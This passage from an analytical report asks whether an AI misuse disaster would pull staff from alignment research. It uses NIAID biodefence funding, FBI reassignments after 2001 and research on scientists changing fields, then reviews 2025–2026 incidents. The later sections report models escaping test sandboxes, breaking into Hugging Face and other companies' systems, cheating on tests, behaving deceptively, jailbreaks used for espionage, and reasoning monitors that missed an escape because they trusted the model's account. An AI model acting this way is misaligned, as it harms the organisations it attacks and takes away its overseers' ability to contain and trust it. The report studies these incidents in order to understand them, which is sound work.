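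Some of the money also went to research that was not aimed at a particular microbe. In *The NIH Biomedical Research Response to the Threat of Bioterrorism*, Anthony Fauci (2005), then director of NIAID, told a congressional subcommittee about a large programme on innate immunity, the body's first and least specific line of defence. He hoped it would lead to drugs that each worked against many pathogens. Such drugs would be useful in ordinary hospitals as well as after an attack.

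This evidence does not show what fraction of the $1,658 million helped people outside biodefence. NIAID published no estimate, and it had a strong incentive to describe its biodefence work as broadly useful.

### When the growth stopped

The NIH's budget finished doubling in 2003 and grew slowly after that. The next table shows NIAID's research project grants, the standard awards to scientists for specific projects.

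| | 2001 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 (estimate) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biodefence grants | 95 | 491 | 741 | 887 |
| Other grants | 3,242 | 3,478 | 3,376 | 3,280 |
| Money for other grants | $1,324 million | $1,483 million | $1,565 million | $1,622 million |

The number of other grants peaked in 2003 and then fell by 198, or about 6%, in two years. Total funding for them rose slightly over that period, but the average grant rose from about $426,000 a year to $495,000, so the money paid for fewer projects. NIAID blamed rising costs in a flat budget and denied making any cuts. There were still a few more of these grants in 2005 than in 2001.

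Biodefence does not seem to have grown at the expense of NIAID's other research from 2003 to 2005. Its grants nearly doubled, but much of the increase came from within the biodefence budget. In 2003 Congress had put a further $371 million for biodefence laboratories into a separate NIH building account, and from 2004 that money went to research instead. When that money is counted in both years, biodefence and NIAID's other research each grew by about 8%.

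Equal treatment was still a choice, because biodefence's 8%, about $125 million, could have funded roughly 250 other grants at the 2005 average, more than the 198 that disappeared. NIAID may not have been free to spend the money that way, since the administration and Congress had provided it for biodefence. But a new programme can hurt an old one even without taking any of its existing money, because once growth stops, the two compete for any increase.

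The shortage also reached well beyond NIAID. In *Response to: "Rescuing the NIH before it is too late"*, Ruiz Bravo (2006), the official in charge of NIH grants to outside researchers, explained for the agency why so many applicants were failing. Applications for research project grants had risen by 24% between 2003 and 2005, largely because universities had expanded during the budget doubling, and by 2005 only 22.3% succeeded. Ruiz Bravo did not mention biodefence, and scientists who studied cancer or the heart faced the same difficulty, so most of the pressure seems to have come from the end of the doubling.

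At NIAID in 2004, 25.9% of applications for biodefence grants succeeded, compared with 23.5% of other applications. A microbiologist who stayed out of biodefence therefore had only a slightly lower chance of funding.

### The bill for the anthrax vaccine

In 2003, NIAID's director described diverting resources to biodefence from research on other important infections. But in its 2005 reply, NIAID wrote that biodefence funds "did not and will not divert resources" from such research.

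According to *The growing pains of biodefense* (Birmingham, 2003), the White House budget office and two government departments urgently wanted 25 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, and took the unusual step of making NIAID pay for them. The NIH had never bought medicines before. Fauci said that the budget office had agreed to add $250 million to NIAID's budget for the vaccine. Congress then objected that the NIH should not be buying medicines and removed the money, but left the order in place, which Fauci called an "unfunded mandate".

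Officials recalculated the cost at $233 million, and NIAID spread it over 2003 and 2004. Half of the 2003 portion came from biodefence and half from AIDS and other research. Fauci planned to take all of the 2004 portion from biodefence. The $233 million therefore overstates what other fields lost. If the two portions were equal, other fields lost about $58 million, a little over 2% of their 2003 budget.

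To raise the money, NIAID shortened the grants it made in 2003 by six months, so a five-year grant lasted four and a half years. Mario Stevenson, an HIV researcher at the University of Massachusetts, complained that almost everyone with a NIAID grant was affected and would have to compete for renewal earlier. Biodefence researchers lost time too, including a team working on anthrax drugs. AIDS researchers were the angriest, and they persuaded Congressman Henry Waxman and Senator Jeff Bingaman to ask for the decision to be reversed. Doug Richman, who ran an AIDS research centre in San Diego, told Birmingham that similar rearrangements had already forced it to close for a time in 2002, and that NIAID had never explained them clearly.

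This is the best evidence in the episode that biodefence caused an absolute loss. The loss was small and meant to be temporary. It happened because somebody with authority over NIAID demanded a particular defence quickly and nobody supplied the money for it.

### What the access rules did to research

Congress also changed who could work with dangerous microbes. After the attack, the FBI asked the CDC for a list of every laboratory that held anthrax. The CDC's list was probably incomplete, because since 1997 only laboratories that shipped or received such microbes had needed to register. Two laws, passed in October 2001 and June 2002, required laboratories holding any of the "select agents", a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins, to register and accept inspections. These laboratories could give access only to people who had a legitimate need and had been checked by the government. By the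 end of 2012 the CDC and the Agriculture Department had approved more than 13,000 people.

These rules closely resemble the identity checks that AI companies use for their less restricted models. In 2010 a team led by Elizabeth Casman of Carnegie Mellon University tried to measure the laws' effect on science by counting papers. As a control, the team used Klebsiella pneumoniae, a common hospital bacterium that the laws didn't cover. CIDRAP's *News Scan* (2010) reported the team's conclusion that the laws had not stifled research on anthrax and Ebola but had made it more expensive.

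| Microbe | Papers per $1 million before 2002 | Papers per $1 million after 2002 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthrax | 17 | 3 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 |
| Klebsiella (no access rules) | 26 | 17 |

The headline two- to fivefold increase in cost per paper isn't adjusted for the control, Klebsiella. Klebsiella papers also became about 1.5 times as expensive, which the access rules can't explain. After adjusting for that rise, the cost of an anthrax paper increased about 3.7-fold and that of an Ebola paper about 1.5-fold.

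Even those figures overstate the effect of the rules. Morse, who worked at the CDC and helped design the original regulations, points out that the team didn't consider what kind of research the money paid for. Animal studies in high-security laboratories are expensive under any rules. NIAID was also pushing its biodefence scientists to develop vaccines and drugs, and a dollar spent testing a vaccine will produce fewer papers than one spent on basic biology.

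In other respects the field did well. The number of papers per year rose markedly, more institutions took part, and new scientists joined, though many did not stay. Collaboration with foreign scientists shrank for anthrax but not for Ebola. But the team studied only the field that had received the money, so its results can't establish whether the rest of microbiology lost out.

A survey from 2004 and 2005 is more relevant to that question. About 40% of the select-agent researchers who responded said they had used research money to pay for security improvements that the rules required. This resembles the vaccine bill on a smaller scale, because Congress imposed a duty and some laboratories paid for it with money intended for experiments.

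Most researchers accepted the rules in principle. In a later survey that Morse cites, 93% of investigators agreed that the government should regulate these microbes. It is much harder to know whether the rules prevented any attacks. Laboratories reported no thefts between 2004 and 2010, but nobody can count the thefts that would have happened without the rules.

### A shift that lasted more than twenty years

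Some of the anthrax money went into buildings. By July 2005 NIAID was supporting two national laboratories that could contain any known pathogen and nine regional ones with the next-highest level of containment, with two more to follow that year. It had also set up ten regional research centres, partly to train new biodefence scientists. Laboratories and newly trained scientists need grants for decades, so this kind of spending is hard to reverse even if the fear that prompted it fades.

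In February 2026 about a third of NIAID's $6.6 billion budget still went to biodefence and emerging infections, according to Scientific American's *Key NIH research institute told to remove references to 'pandemic preparedness'*. Biodefence had 39% in 2005. The categories aren't identical, but the figures suggest a fairly stable share.

New leaders changed the institute's course in 2026. In *The new vision from the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases*, Taubenberger, Powers and Bhattacharya (2026) described biodefence and pandemic preparedness as one of NIAID's three main aims over the past quarter of a century. They replaced the three aims with two, on infections that Americans face now and on immunology. One reason they gave was that NIAID's work had neither prevented the COVID-19 pandemic nor spared the country a very high death rate. It took another disaster, and a political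 fight over how officials had handled it, to remove biodefence from the list, about two decades after researchers had hoped in 2005 that the priority would soon pass.

### What carries over to AI

The response to the anthrax letters suggests that alignment's share of AI safety work would probably fall sharply after an AI misuse attack, even if the attack killed few people. Biodefence went from 2% of NIAID's budget to 32% in two years. Alignment researchers most fear an absolute loss, but NIAID's other research as a whole did not suffer one because so much new money arrived.

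Whether AI safety would get new money depends on who pays. Congress could give NIAID another $1.5 billion that the institute didn't have to earn. An AI company has to fund a better filter from its own revenue or from its investors, so any government order to build one is an unfunded mandate in Fauci's sense. The vaccine episode is therefore a better guide than the budget table. A fast-growing company might absorb the cost easily, but one in financial trouble would have to look for projects to cut or shorten, and research that no release depends on would be an obvious candidate.

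NIAID also had many scientists seeking funding. Its success rate in 2004 implies that it turned down around 2,700 applications for non-biodefence grants that year. Some of those applicants could surely do biodefence work, so the programme could grow without taking many scientists from other laboratories. If AI companies need people who can train a detector on a model's internal activity, they may find far fewer available.

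Alignment research could also grow overall while one kind of it shrinks. At NIAID, tuberculosis and malaria research did well, while research on model organisms may have shrunk by a third. After an AI attack, alignment work with an obvious use, such as monitoring agents for dangerous actions, might gain support, while more theoretical work on how models acquire aims might lose researchers. Outsiders would struggle to notice this loss without a public database of grants like the one the microbiologists searched.

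The number of NIAID's non-biodefence grants began to fall in 2004, three years after the letters. It had reached a record high in 2003, so anyone who checked that year would have concluded that there was no harm. Similarly, if an AI company expanded all its safety teams after an attack, any harm to alignment research might not show until the company's growth slowed.

Finally, NIAID could attract scientists to biodefence but could not order them to work on it. A university microbiologist who preferred to study harmless bacteria could keep applying for grants to do so, with nearly the same chance of success. By contrast, alignment researchers at an AI company are employees, and their managers can reassign them at short notice.

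## Cases where staff were moved: the FBI after 2001 and scientists during COVID-19

After the anthrax letters, NIAID could expand biodefence without shrinking its other research overall, because Congress provided new money and many scientists were already looking for grants. The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had no similar pool of available investigators after September 11. Congress paid for extra agents, but recruiting and training them took time and the bureau wanted people on terrorism cases at once, so it moved agents from the squads that investigated drugs, fraud and violent crime.

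### How many agents the FBI moved

How much the FBI's staffing of traditional crime changed after 2001 depends on whether one counts posts or working time. *The External Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization Efforts* (Justice Department Office of the Inspector General, 2005) reports both. Traditional crime, the report's term, covers drugs, organised crime, violent crime, white-collar crime and civil rights.

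| Field agents on traditional crime | Fiscal 2000 | Fiscal 2004 | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Posts in the staffing plan | 6,896 | 5,753 | −1,143 |
| Agents actually doing the work | 6,664 | 4,474 | −2,190 |

The actual loss was nearly twice the planned one, or a third of the agents who had been doing this work. FBI officials mainly blamed an order that no terrorism-related matter should go unaddressed. When leads came in, field offices borrowed agents from criminal squads, regardless of the plan. One office merged its squads for bank robbery, fugitives and cargo theft into a single squad about the size of one of the originals.

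The FBI planned for 9,138 field agents in 2000 and 9,276 in 2004, an increase of only 1.5%. The share assigned to crime of all kinds, including cyber crime, fell from 75.5% to 64.9%. The break-even formula, g × s′/s, gives 1.015 × 64.9/75.5 = 0.87, a 13% drop in agents assigned to crime. The total number of field agents would have had to grow by 16% to prevent that drop. NIAID's other research lost a much bigger share of NIAID's budget, but its funding still rose because the budget more than doubled.

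Congress tried to enlarge the FBI. *FBI Transformation* (2004), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that the field force grew by 7% between 2002 and 2004, though GAO counted agents somewhat differently. The FBI kept borrowing agents from criminal work throughout this period.

### Whether other agencies filled the gap

Drug investigations lost the most agents, partly because another agency could do the work. According to the Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *The Internal Effects of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Reprioritization* (2004), officials considered whether the FBI was the only agency working on a type of crime. The Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) already led federal work on drugs. Of the 674 posts that GAO counted as permanently moved to counterterrorism and counterintelligence, about 550 came from the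 drug programme. The FBI opened 1,447 drug cases in 2001 and 587 in 2003, a fall of about 60%.

GAO also counted the cases that each agency sent to federal prosecutors, which gives a rough idea of how much others made up.

| Cases sent to prosecutors, fiscal 2001 to 2003 | FBI | Other federal agencies | All federal agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drugs | −39% | +4% | −2% |
| White-collar crime | −23% | +15% | −6% |
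| Violent crime | −10% | +49% | +29% |

Drug cases from other agencies rose by a small percentage, which nearly offset the FBI's large fall because the FBI had supplied only about an eighth of the cases. GAO called the overall effect inconclusive. It warned that the full effect might take years to appear, because prosecutors were still receiving cases that investigators had opened before the attacks. In the inspector general's later count, drug cases from all agencies fell by 10% between 2000 and 2004. That result is more worrying than GAO's, although the two counts start in different years and don't match exactly.

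The DEA's hiring lagged well behind its funding. By early 2004 the FBI had 597 fewer agents working on drug cases than in 2001, and the DEA had added only 139, less than a quarter of the loss. The DEA already had money for several hundred more. It expected to fill 216 posts from the 2003 budget by the end of fiscal 2004, and 365 posts from the 2004 budget during fiscal 2005. It was deliberately hiring slowly because new agents need training, offices, cars and equipment. If everything went to plan, the two agencies together would have more drug agents in fiscal 2005 than before the attacks about four years earlier.

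Financial-crime investigations fared worse, with the number of cases the FBI opened falling by 40% between 2000 and 2004, from 17,402 to 10,463. The steepest cut was to investigations of frauds of less than $100,000 against banks and other financial institutions, which went from 111 agents to 20. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that no other agency had substantially filled this gap. Local police often lacked the money, expertise or legal authority to take on such cases. A federal prosecutor told GAO that criminals seemed to know the FBI's new minimum for opening a case and were passing counterfeit cheques for just under it.

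Of the 1,265 state and local agencies that replied to the inspector general's survey, only 9% reported that the FBI's shift had hurt their white-collar investigations, while 11% thought it had helped. The complaints about bank fraud came mostly from interviews, although the auditors had chosen some of the interviewees because they had reported an effect.

The FBI planned to cut 118 white-collar crime posts between 2000 and 2004, but by 2003 it had 321 fewer agents working on these crimes, according to an earlier audit by the Office of the Inspector General. Being a high official priority only partly protected an area from cuts. The FBI put more agents on corporate fraud, its top priority in financial crime, but public corruption, its top priority in all criminal work, lost agents until at least 2004. The FBI later gave the auditors evidence of a significant recovery in 2005.

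After the 2008 financial crisis, critics argued that the move to counterterrorism had left mortgage fraud under-policed. The 2005 audit gives this some support, because it found the clearest gap in fraud against financial institutions, and lenders are often the victims of mortgage fraud. But the audit's figures stop in 2004, and the gap was widest for small frauds, whereas many home loans exceed $100,000. The FBI might also have assigned any extra fraud agents to something else. Even if more agents had worked on mortgage fraud, the crisis might not have been milder, since a lender can make ruinous loans without breaking the law. The critics' claim is plausible, but the audits can't establish it.

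The benefit to the FBI's counterterrorism work is also hard to measure. The bureau sent prosecutors 1,821 counterterrorism cases in 2003, up from 236 in 2001. TRAC, a research group that collects federal enforcement records, concluded from data on convictions that the bureau had not achieved its new priorities. But convictions are a poor test of a programme meant to prevent attacks, and neither case counts nor convictions measure how good former drug investigators were at counterterrorism.

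### What it takes to move a scientist

Research on scientists is better evidence of how well people do in unfamiliar work and what it takes to move them into it. Unlike FBI agents, whom the bureau can reassign, university scientists usually have to be persuaded to move, often with a grant.

In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) measured how readily scientists change topics for funding. The NIH lets scientists propose almost any health-related project, but it also sets money aside for topics it wants more people to study and invites applications. Myers compared each invitation with scientists' earlier publications, using a measure that rates two texts as similar if they share many topics, especially rare ones. The more an invitation resembled a scientist's past work, the more likely that scientist was to apply. The amount of money offered also mattered, but much less. According to the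 American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity had roughly 100 times the effect on a scientist's likelihood of applying as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers then calculated that, to get a scientist to move to a topic one standard deviation less familiar, a funder had to offer about four times as much expected grant funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it). The abstract of an earlier version, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put the extra cost at $1 million a year and called a move of this size qualitatively small.

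An example in the paper's appendix shows how small a distance of one standard deviation is. Suppose a scientist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A very similar next project would test a dengue vaccine in the same species. A project one standard deviation further away would still use rhesus monkeys, but would test a DNA vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. Myers estimates that the scientist would need the fourfold increase to prefer this project to the dengue one.

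The estimate may not apply after a disaster. NIH staff told Myers that they often use these invitations to fill gaps in subjects that drew few applications, so scientists may have been unusually reluctant to respond. After an attack, many researchers would want to help, and some would move without extra money. Myers also found that the scientists who applied for the targeted grants seemed to be more productive, and the value of their additional work may exceed the extra cost.

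Many scientists did want to help during COVID-19. In *The Impact of the COVID-19 Pandemic on Scientific Research*, Riccaboni and Verginer (2021) used the subject headings that librarians attach to medical papers to rate how closely each topic was related to COVID-19. They then compared how related and unrelated topics fared once the pandemic began. Papers on related topics became much more likely to appear in high-impact journals. They also cite early evidence that research grants and output shifted towards COVID-19 in 2020. Journals have limited space, so printing more papers related to COVID-19 meant printing fewer on other topics, which gave scientists a reason to move even if nobody offered them a grant.

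In *The pivot penalty in research*, published in Nature in 2025, Ryan Hill and colleagues used millions of papers and patents to study how researchers' work fared when they moved into new areas. They scored each paper by comparing the journals it cited with those its author had cited before, from 0 for the same mix of journals to 1 for no overlap. The papers closest to the author's earlier work were about three times as likely as those furthest from it to be among the most cited 5% in their field and year, and the penalty for moving further had grown over five decades. Papers about COVID-19 attracted unusually many citations as a group, but even among these, the further authors had moved from their earlier work, the less impact their papers had.

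Citations are an imperfect measure of quality, since a newcomer may get fewer for equally good work. An anonymous reviewer of an earlier draft praised the data but thought the study had neglected the benefits of changing direction (*Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"*, 2025). The reviewer also suggested other explanations, such as the timing of rewards and changes in what journals want, and questioned the use of journals rather than fields to measure distance. Another doubt is that people might change subject because their work is already going badly. The pandemic result helps with this doubt because many scientists had an obvious outside reason to move in 2020.

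Changing subject early in a career also seems to set researchers back. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) followed applicants to PhD programmes at one large American research university. Students who enrolled in a new discipline were slower or less likely to finish. For the average switch, the chance of graduating at any given point was 10.7% lower. The study found no reliable evidence that switchers made up for this with outstanding publications. Switchers already had slightly weaker academic records, and one university's students may not be typical.

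### How far alignment researchers would have to move

Nobody has a reliable count of the people who can do alignment research, and any count would depend on the definition of alignment. A disaster's effect on alignment research would depend on the smaller number of people who could quickly improve a misuse filter, and on how many of them now work on alignment.

If that group is small, an AI company is in the FBI's position, because money can't enlarge the group by much in the first year. If product engineers can do most of the work, the company's position is closer to NIAID's. Anthropic's transfer of about 150 product engineers in April 2026 suggests that a large company can find plenty of general engineers. It is less clear that such a company could find people who can train a detector on a model's internal activity.

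That job is close to some alignment research. Hoagy Cunningham's move from interpretability to Anthropic's classifiers was a small change of subject. An alignment researcher who builds monitors for disobedient models would have even less to learn, while one who works on the theory of how models acquire their aims would have much more. The switching costs that Myers and Hill describe would therefore be a considerable barrier to moving theorists but almost none to moving monitoring or interpretability researchers. After an attack, a company would probably move the people who could be useful within a month.

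Myers's fourfold figure would overstate the cost of moving most of these people. Myers notes that a single piece of laboratory equipment in biology can cost more than $100,000. Someone who moves from alignment to misuse defence can keep using the same computers, and a manager can reassign staff without outbidding anyone. The figure is more relevant to university researchers, such as those with grants from Britain's Alignment Project. A funder would have to offer them a lot of money to change subject, so their work might be more likely to continue after a disaster than similar work inside a company.

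Outside researchers could not easily replace the company's work, however, because they usually can't study an unreleased model. Local police had a similar problem, since they often had no authority over the frauds that the FBI stopped investigating. A company might still cut alignment research because other organisations do it too, just as the FBI cut drug investigations because the DEA also did them. But the DEA investigates only drugs, so September 11 gave it no reason to stop. Rival AI companies would face the same pressure after an attack and might all cut alignment research at once.

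The FBI's order that no terrorism lead should go unaddressed closely resembles an AI company's rule against releasing a model with a known jailbreak, and neither rule limits how many staff it can require. The FBI's staffing plan recorded only about half of the resulting loss of staff from other work. Auditors found the rest because agents log how they spend their time. AI companies publish no such records, so people outside a company would not know if half of its alignment team spent the year after an attack working on filters while remaining on the team.

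### Whether people come back

Some FBI officials told GAO that the experienced agents who had left drug work were unlikely to return to it. The head of the bureau's drug section hoped only that the section would have to lend out fewer agents in future. GAO wrote less than three years after the attacks, so some agents may have returned later. Riccaboni and Verginer's paper dates from February 2021, too early to show whether scientists returned to their old subjects after the pandemic.

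When changing research areas takes a lot of time and effort, people move more slowly, which gives a company time to hire somebody else. But more work is also lost when they return. Suppose a company moves ten alignment researchers to misuse defence for six months, and each needs three months to catch up on returning. Alignment research loses 90 researcher-months of work instead of 60. Catching up might take longer in a field that changes as quickly as AI, even for someone whose temporary job used the same skills.

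Researchers who are good at the new job may never get the chance to return to alignment research. Attackers keep adapting, so a company that has just learned how much it needs its filters would be reluctant to give up the people who best understand them. By then the alignment team might have dropped the researchers' old projects, and a manager would need a reason to restart them.

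## What companies did after the AI incidents of 2025 and 2026

AI companies have already had to decide, on a small scale, how to assign staff after an incident. From late 2025, attackers misused AI models against governments and businesses. In the summer of 2026, several companies also disclosed cases of misalignment, in which their own models had attacked real organisations without authorisation during tests. Comparing the companies' responses to the two kinds of incident gives a rough test of whether the kind of incident determines the safety work that follows.

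| Incident | What happened | Main response |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Misuse: espionage campaign, disclosed November 2025 | A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude against about thirty organisations | Closed accounts, warned victims, improved detection and classifiers |
| Misuse: Mexican government breach, reported February 2026 | An unknown attacker used Claude to get into government networks | Closed accounts, fed examples of misuse back to Claude |
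| Misuse: attacks and software flaws of autumn 2026 | A hacker sent AI agents against more than 1,200 websites, and researchers using AI found serious flaws in software behind most of the web | Software repairs |
| Misalignment: OpenAI, July 2026 | Models escaped a closed test and broke into Hugging Face | Paused training, isolated and monitored models more closely, changed alignment training and tests |
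| Misalignment: Anthropic, disclosed July to September 2026 | Models attacked real organisations in four tests | Paused tests and some training, added monitoring, studied the causes, added alignment tests |
| Misalignment: Meta and Google, disclosed August and September 2026 | Models got into other companies' systems during tests | Meta blamed an outside tester's configuration error |

Most of the detail comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, which published long accounts of what they changed.

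### When people used AI to attack

In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80% to 90% of the attackers' work. The attackers broke into a small number of their targets. Anthropic spent ten days investigating the campaign's extent, closing accounts as it found them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. It then expanded its detection systems and built better classifiers to flag malicious activity. The announcement did not mention a pause in training or new alignment research.

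Anthropic had trained Claude extensively to avoid harmful behaviour, but the attackers still got its help. The company could have drawn a different lesson from this and asked why the training had not prevented it. Better detection could stop the next campaign even if the company never finds out why.

The response to the Mexican breach was similar. Claims Journal (2026) reported that researchers at the security firm Gambit found an attacker had used Claude against several state governments, Mexico City's civil registry and a water utility. Claude warned the user about malicious intent at first but eventually complied. An Anthropic representative said that the company had banned the accounts and that it feeds examples of malicious activity back into Claude. The representative also said that Claude Opus 4.6, then one of the company's newest models, has probes that can disrupt misuse. Of these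 measures, feeding examples back into Claude is the closest to alignment work, and it was presumably meant to make Claude refuse future attackers.

By September 2026 Anthropic had a routine for handling misuse. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted over the previous eight months, including scams, surveillance and biological misuse. In each case a dedicated threat intelligence team stopped the activity, used what it learned to strengthen the company's safeguards and, where appropriate, shared intelligence with the authorities and other companies. As long as attacks stay small enough for such a team to handle, a company has little reason to borrow alignment researchers.

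People outside the AI companies did much of the work after the attacks of autumn 2026. *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the hacker who sent agents against more than 1,200 websites got into about 100 companies, including the farm-equipment maker Deere. The AI tools cost about $5,000, or roughly $50 for each company breached. In October, researchers using AI found two decade-old flaws in PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites.

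Lake (2026) explains in *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* that the remedy for many of that month's incidents was a patch. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit, but that defence had not sped up. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) describe governments and companies rushing to make repairs in *AISN #84*. People who maintain software and run websites do most of that work, so it takes few people away from alignment research.

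The attacks also added to the debate over open-weight models, which anyone can download. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has warned that these models could enable devastating cyber attacks and that governments may need to restrict them. Such restrictions would mainly affect the companies that release open-weight models, and wouldn't require companies that keep their weights private to move researchers away from alignment.

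Reported misuse has kept growing. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public list of reported attacks in which someone used or probably used AI, has 80 entries for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to 17 November. AI carried out part of the attack in 13 of the 2025 cases and 79 of the 2026 cases, a rise from 16% to 45%. The list counts published reports, so some of the increase may come from closer attention. In November, India's cybersecurity agency warned of AI-assisted attacks that had triggered unauthorised payments (The Hacker News, *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms*, 2026). In the newest case, which Microsoft described, an attacker using an AI tool broke into an internet provider, reached subscriber records and compromised three servers within 13 minutes (The Hacker News, *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer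 Servers*, 2026).

OpenAI and Anthropic described doing more alignment work in 2026, though mostly because of what their own models had done. If a steady rise in attacks were enough to pull effort out of alignment research, the effect might have started to show that year.

### OpenAI after Hugging Face

In July 2026, during an internal cybersecurity test, several OpenAI models escaped an environment meant to keep them off the internet. While looking for ways to cheat on the test, they broke into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also got into some of OpenAI's own research systems. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI called the models' actions misaligned and the incident a "warning shot".

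OpenAI could have stopped at better containment, because extending its monitoring to more tests would have been a plausible fix by itself. It already had monitors but did not run them on the tests in which its models got into Hugging Face. It calculated that its current monitoring system would have alerted security staff more than a day before the models got in.

OpenAI stopped research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use internet-connected tools, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its newest models intended for release. This was the first time OpenAI had paused any AI development over safety, according to *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026). Experts told Forlini that the computing power for the investigation alone had probably cost between $4 million and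 $15 million.

OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold for longer. On 18 August it said it wanted more evidence of alignment before going ahead and would study models' behaviour in smaller runs in the meantime. It restarted the large run on 28 August. In explaining the restart, OpenAI cited new safety and security requirements but did not say which alignment results had justified it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the delay was due to alignment and how much to rebuilding secure computer systems.

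OpenAI requires stronger evidence of alignment throughout training, and now applies its main alignment methods at more stages of training its most capable models. It is also improving the systems that score a model's work so that they discourage unsafe behaviour, and training models to be more honest about what they have done.

OpenAI also expanded training on the faults behind the incident. When a task is broken or impossible, a model can earn credit for recognising this, asking for clarification or stopping. The company is building more exercises to teach models to distrust instructions from agents with no authority over them and to stay within their permissions during long tasks.

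OpenAI now monitors more of its training and tests. Detectors run continuously and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity if they can't establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models, but it also helps alignment researchers. OpenAI's investigators used it to trace how cheating had increased during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible.

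Many research jobs stayed paused until OpenAI could move them to more secure systems, and it gave safety and alignment work priority over other research. This implies that the response to a misalignment incident interrupted some alignment experiments.

OpenAI also moved staff to security, safety and alignment, but did not say how many went to each. It told reporters that it was increasing the computing power for understanding how its systems reason and act, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

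OpenAI had been losing safety leaders, including its head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke. In Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Andrew Freedman of the AI safety nonprofit Fathom argues that more researchers would have left without a pause. If Freedman is right, the risk of resignations limits how freely managers can reassign alignment researchers. A company that ordered them all to work on filters after a misuse disaster might lose some to other employers.

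### Astra and its shelved successor

OpenAI was preparing a model called Astra for release that summer. Astra's hacking ability made both misuse and misalignment more dangerous, and OpenAI tested it for both. Astra was not involved in the Hugging Face incident, but one test was based on it. OpenAI ran that test without the safeguards that customers' versions have. The table compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

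| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | Astra |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Refused forbidden cyber requests in jailbreak tests | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to reach off-limits systems in a test based on the Hugging Face incident | 56% | 0% |

OpenAI designed the Hugging Face test after the incident, when it was already training models to avoid similar behaviour. The result is good evidence that the company reduced a known fault, but weaker evidence about faults it hasn't seen yet.

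At first OpenAI planned to give only a small group of testers, including the US government, access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities. According to Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, the company has a commercial interest in widening that access because it sees defensive cybersecurity sales as a critical source of revenue. A company spokesperson said the release had slipped by some weeks because "everything was paused after Hugging Face" and OpenAI then took extra time over safety.

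On 1 September OpenAI called Astra its most aligned model to date. Later that month it shelved the October release of the successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of that model's alignment results. The Wall Street Journal reported that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive and had trouble staying within authorised tasks. GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

The shelving gives OpenAI a commercial reason to fund alignment research. It also suggests that the improvement OpenAI measured in Astra did not carry over reliably to the next model.

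### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

After OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face incident, Anthropic searched its own test records. Its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported three cases on 30 July, including the PyPI case described at the start of this report. The company found a fourth in August. Anthropic at first thought the cases were closer to operational failures than to misalignment, because Claude had described its surroundings as a simulation.

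Anthropic prioritized containment first. According to Anthropic, it paused outside cyber tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own. It built a classifier that blocks a model's attempt to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a person, and it asked outside testers to seal and monitor their test environments. It also paused the riskier parts of reinforcement learning on unreleased models for several weeks. Axios contrasted OpenAI's pause with Anthropic's position in mid-August, when Anthropic insisted that its safeguards made a pause unnecessary for its most capable models. The two companies' actions differed less than this contrast suggests, because Anthropic had stopped some of its own training.

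By 9 September Anthropic had concluded that the cases involved misalignment, and that it had relied too heavily on what Claude wrote about its own beliefs. Staff showed separate copies of Claude Mythos 5 individual pieces of evidence from the PyPI case, without the earlier context. The copies were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system than the model had been during the incident. Anthropic also found that new monitors that read a model's reasoning would have missed this case, because the monitors also accepted that reasoning.

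The incidents led to more alignment work. Anthropic added tests to its pre-release checks, including an exercise that no model can solve within the stated rules. In a simulated version, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic is cautious about the improvement because a simulation may not predict what a model would do to a real company.

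Anthropic had also looked for causes in training. Its researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 real exercises that rewarded cheating or could have. In simulations, this model broke out of its test environment and attacked other companies' systems. Anthropic's public models did not behave as badly in the same simulations. The experiment supports the idea that cheating during training can lead to this kind of attack, but Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning in the PyPI case.

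Anthropic was able to revise its diagnosis only because it had staff who could re-run a model from edited records and examine its internal activity. If they had spent August improving filters, the company might have kept its first explanation and fixed only the test environment. A company that cut alignment research after a misuse disaster could become worse at recognising misalignment, which would make the cut look more justified than it was.

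Meta attributed its model's attack to a configuration error by an independent testing firm, according to a news report republished by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu. Later, in September, The Indian Express reported that Google's Gemini had hacked three companies.

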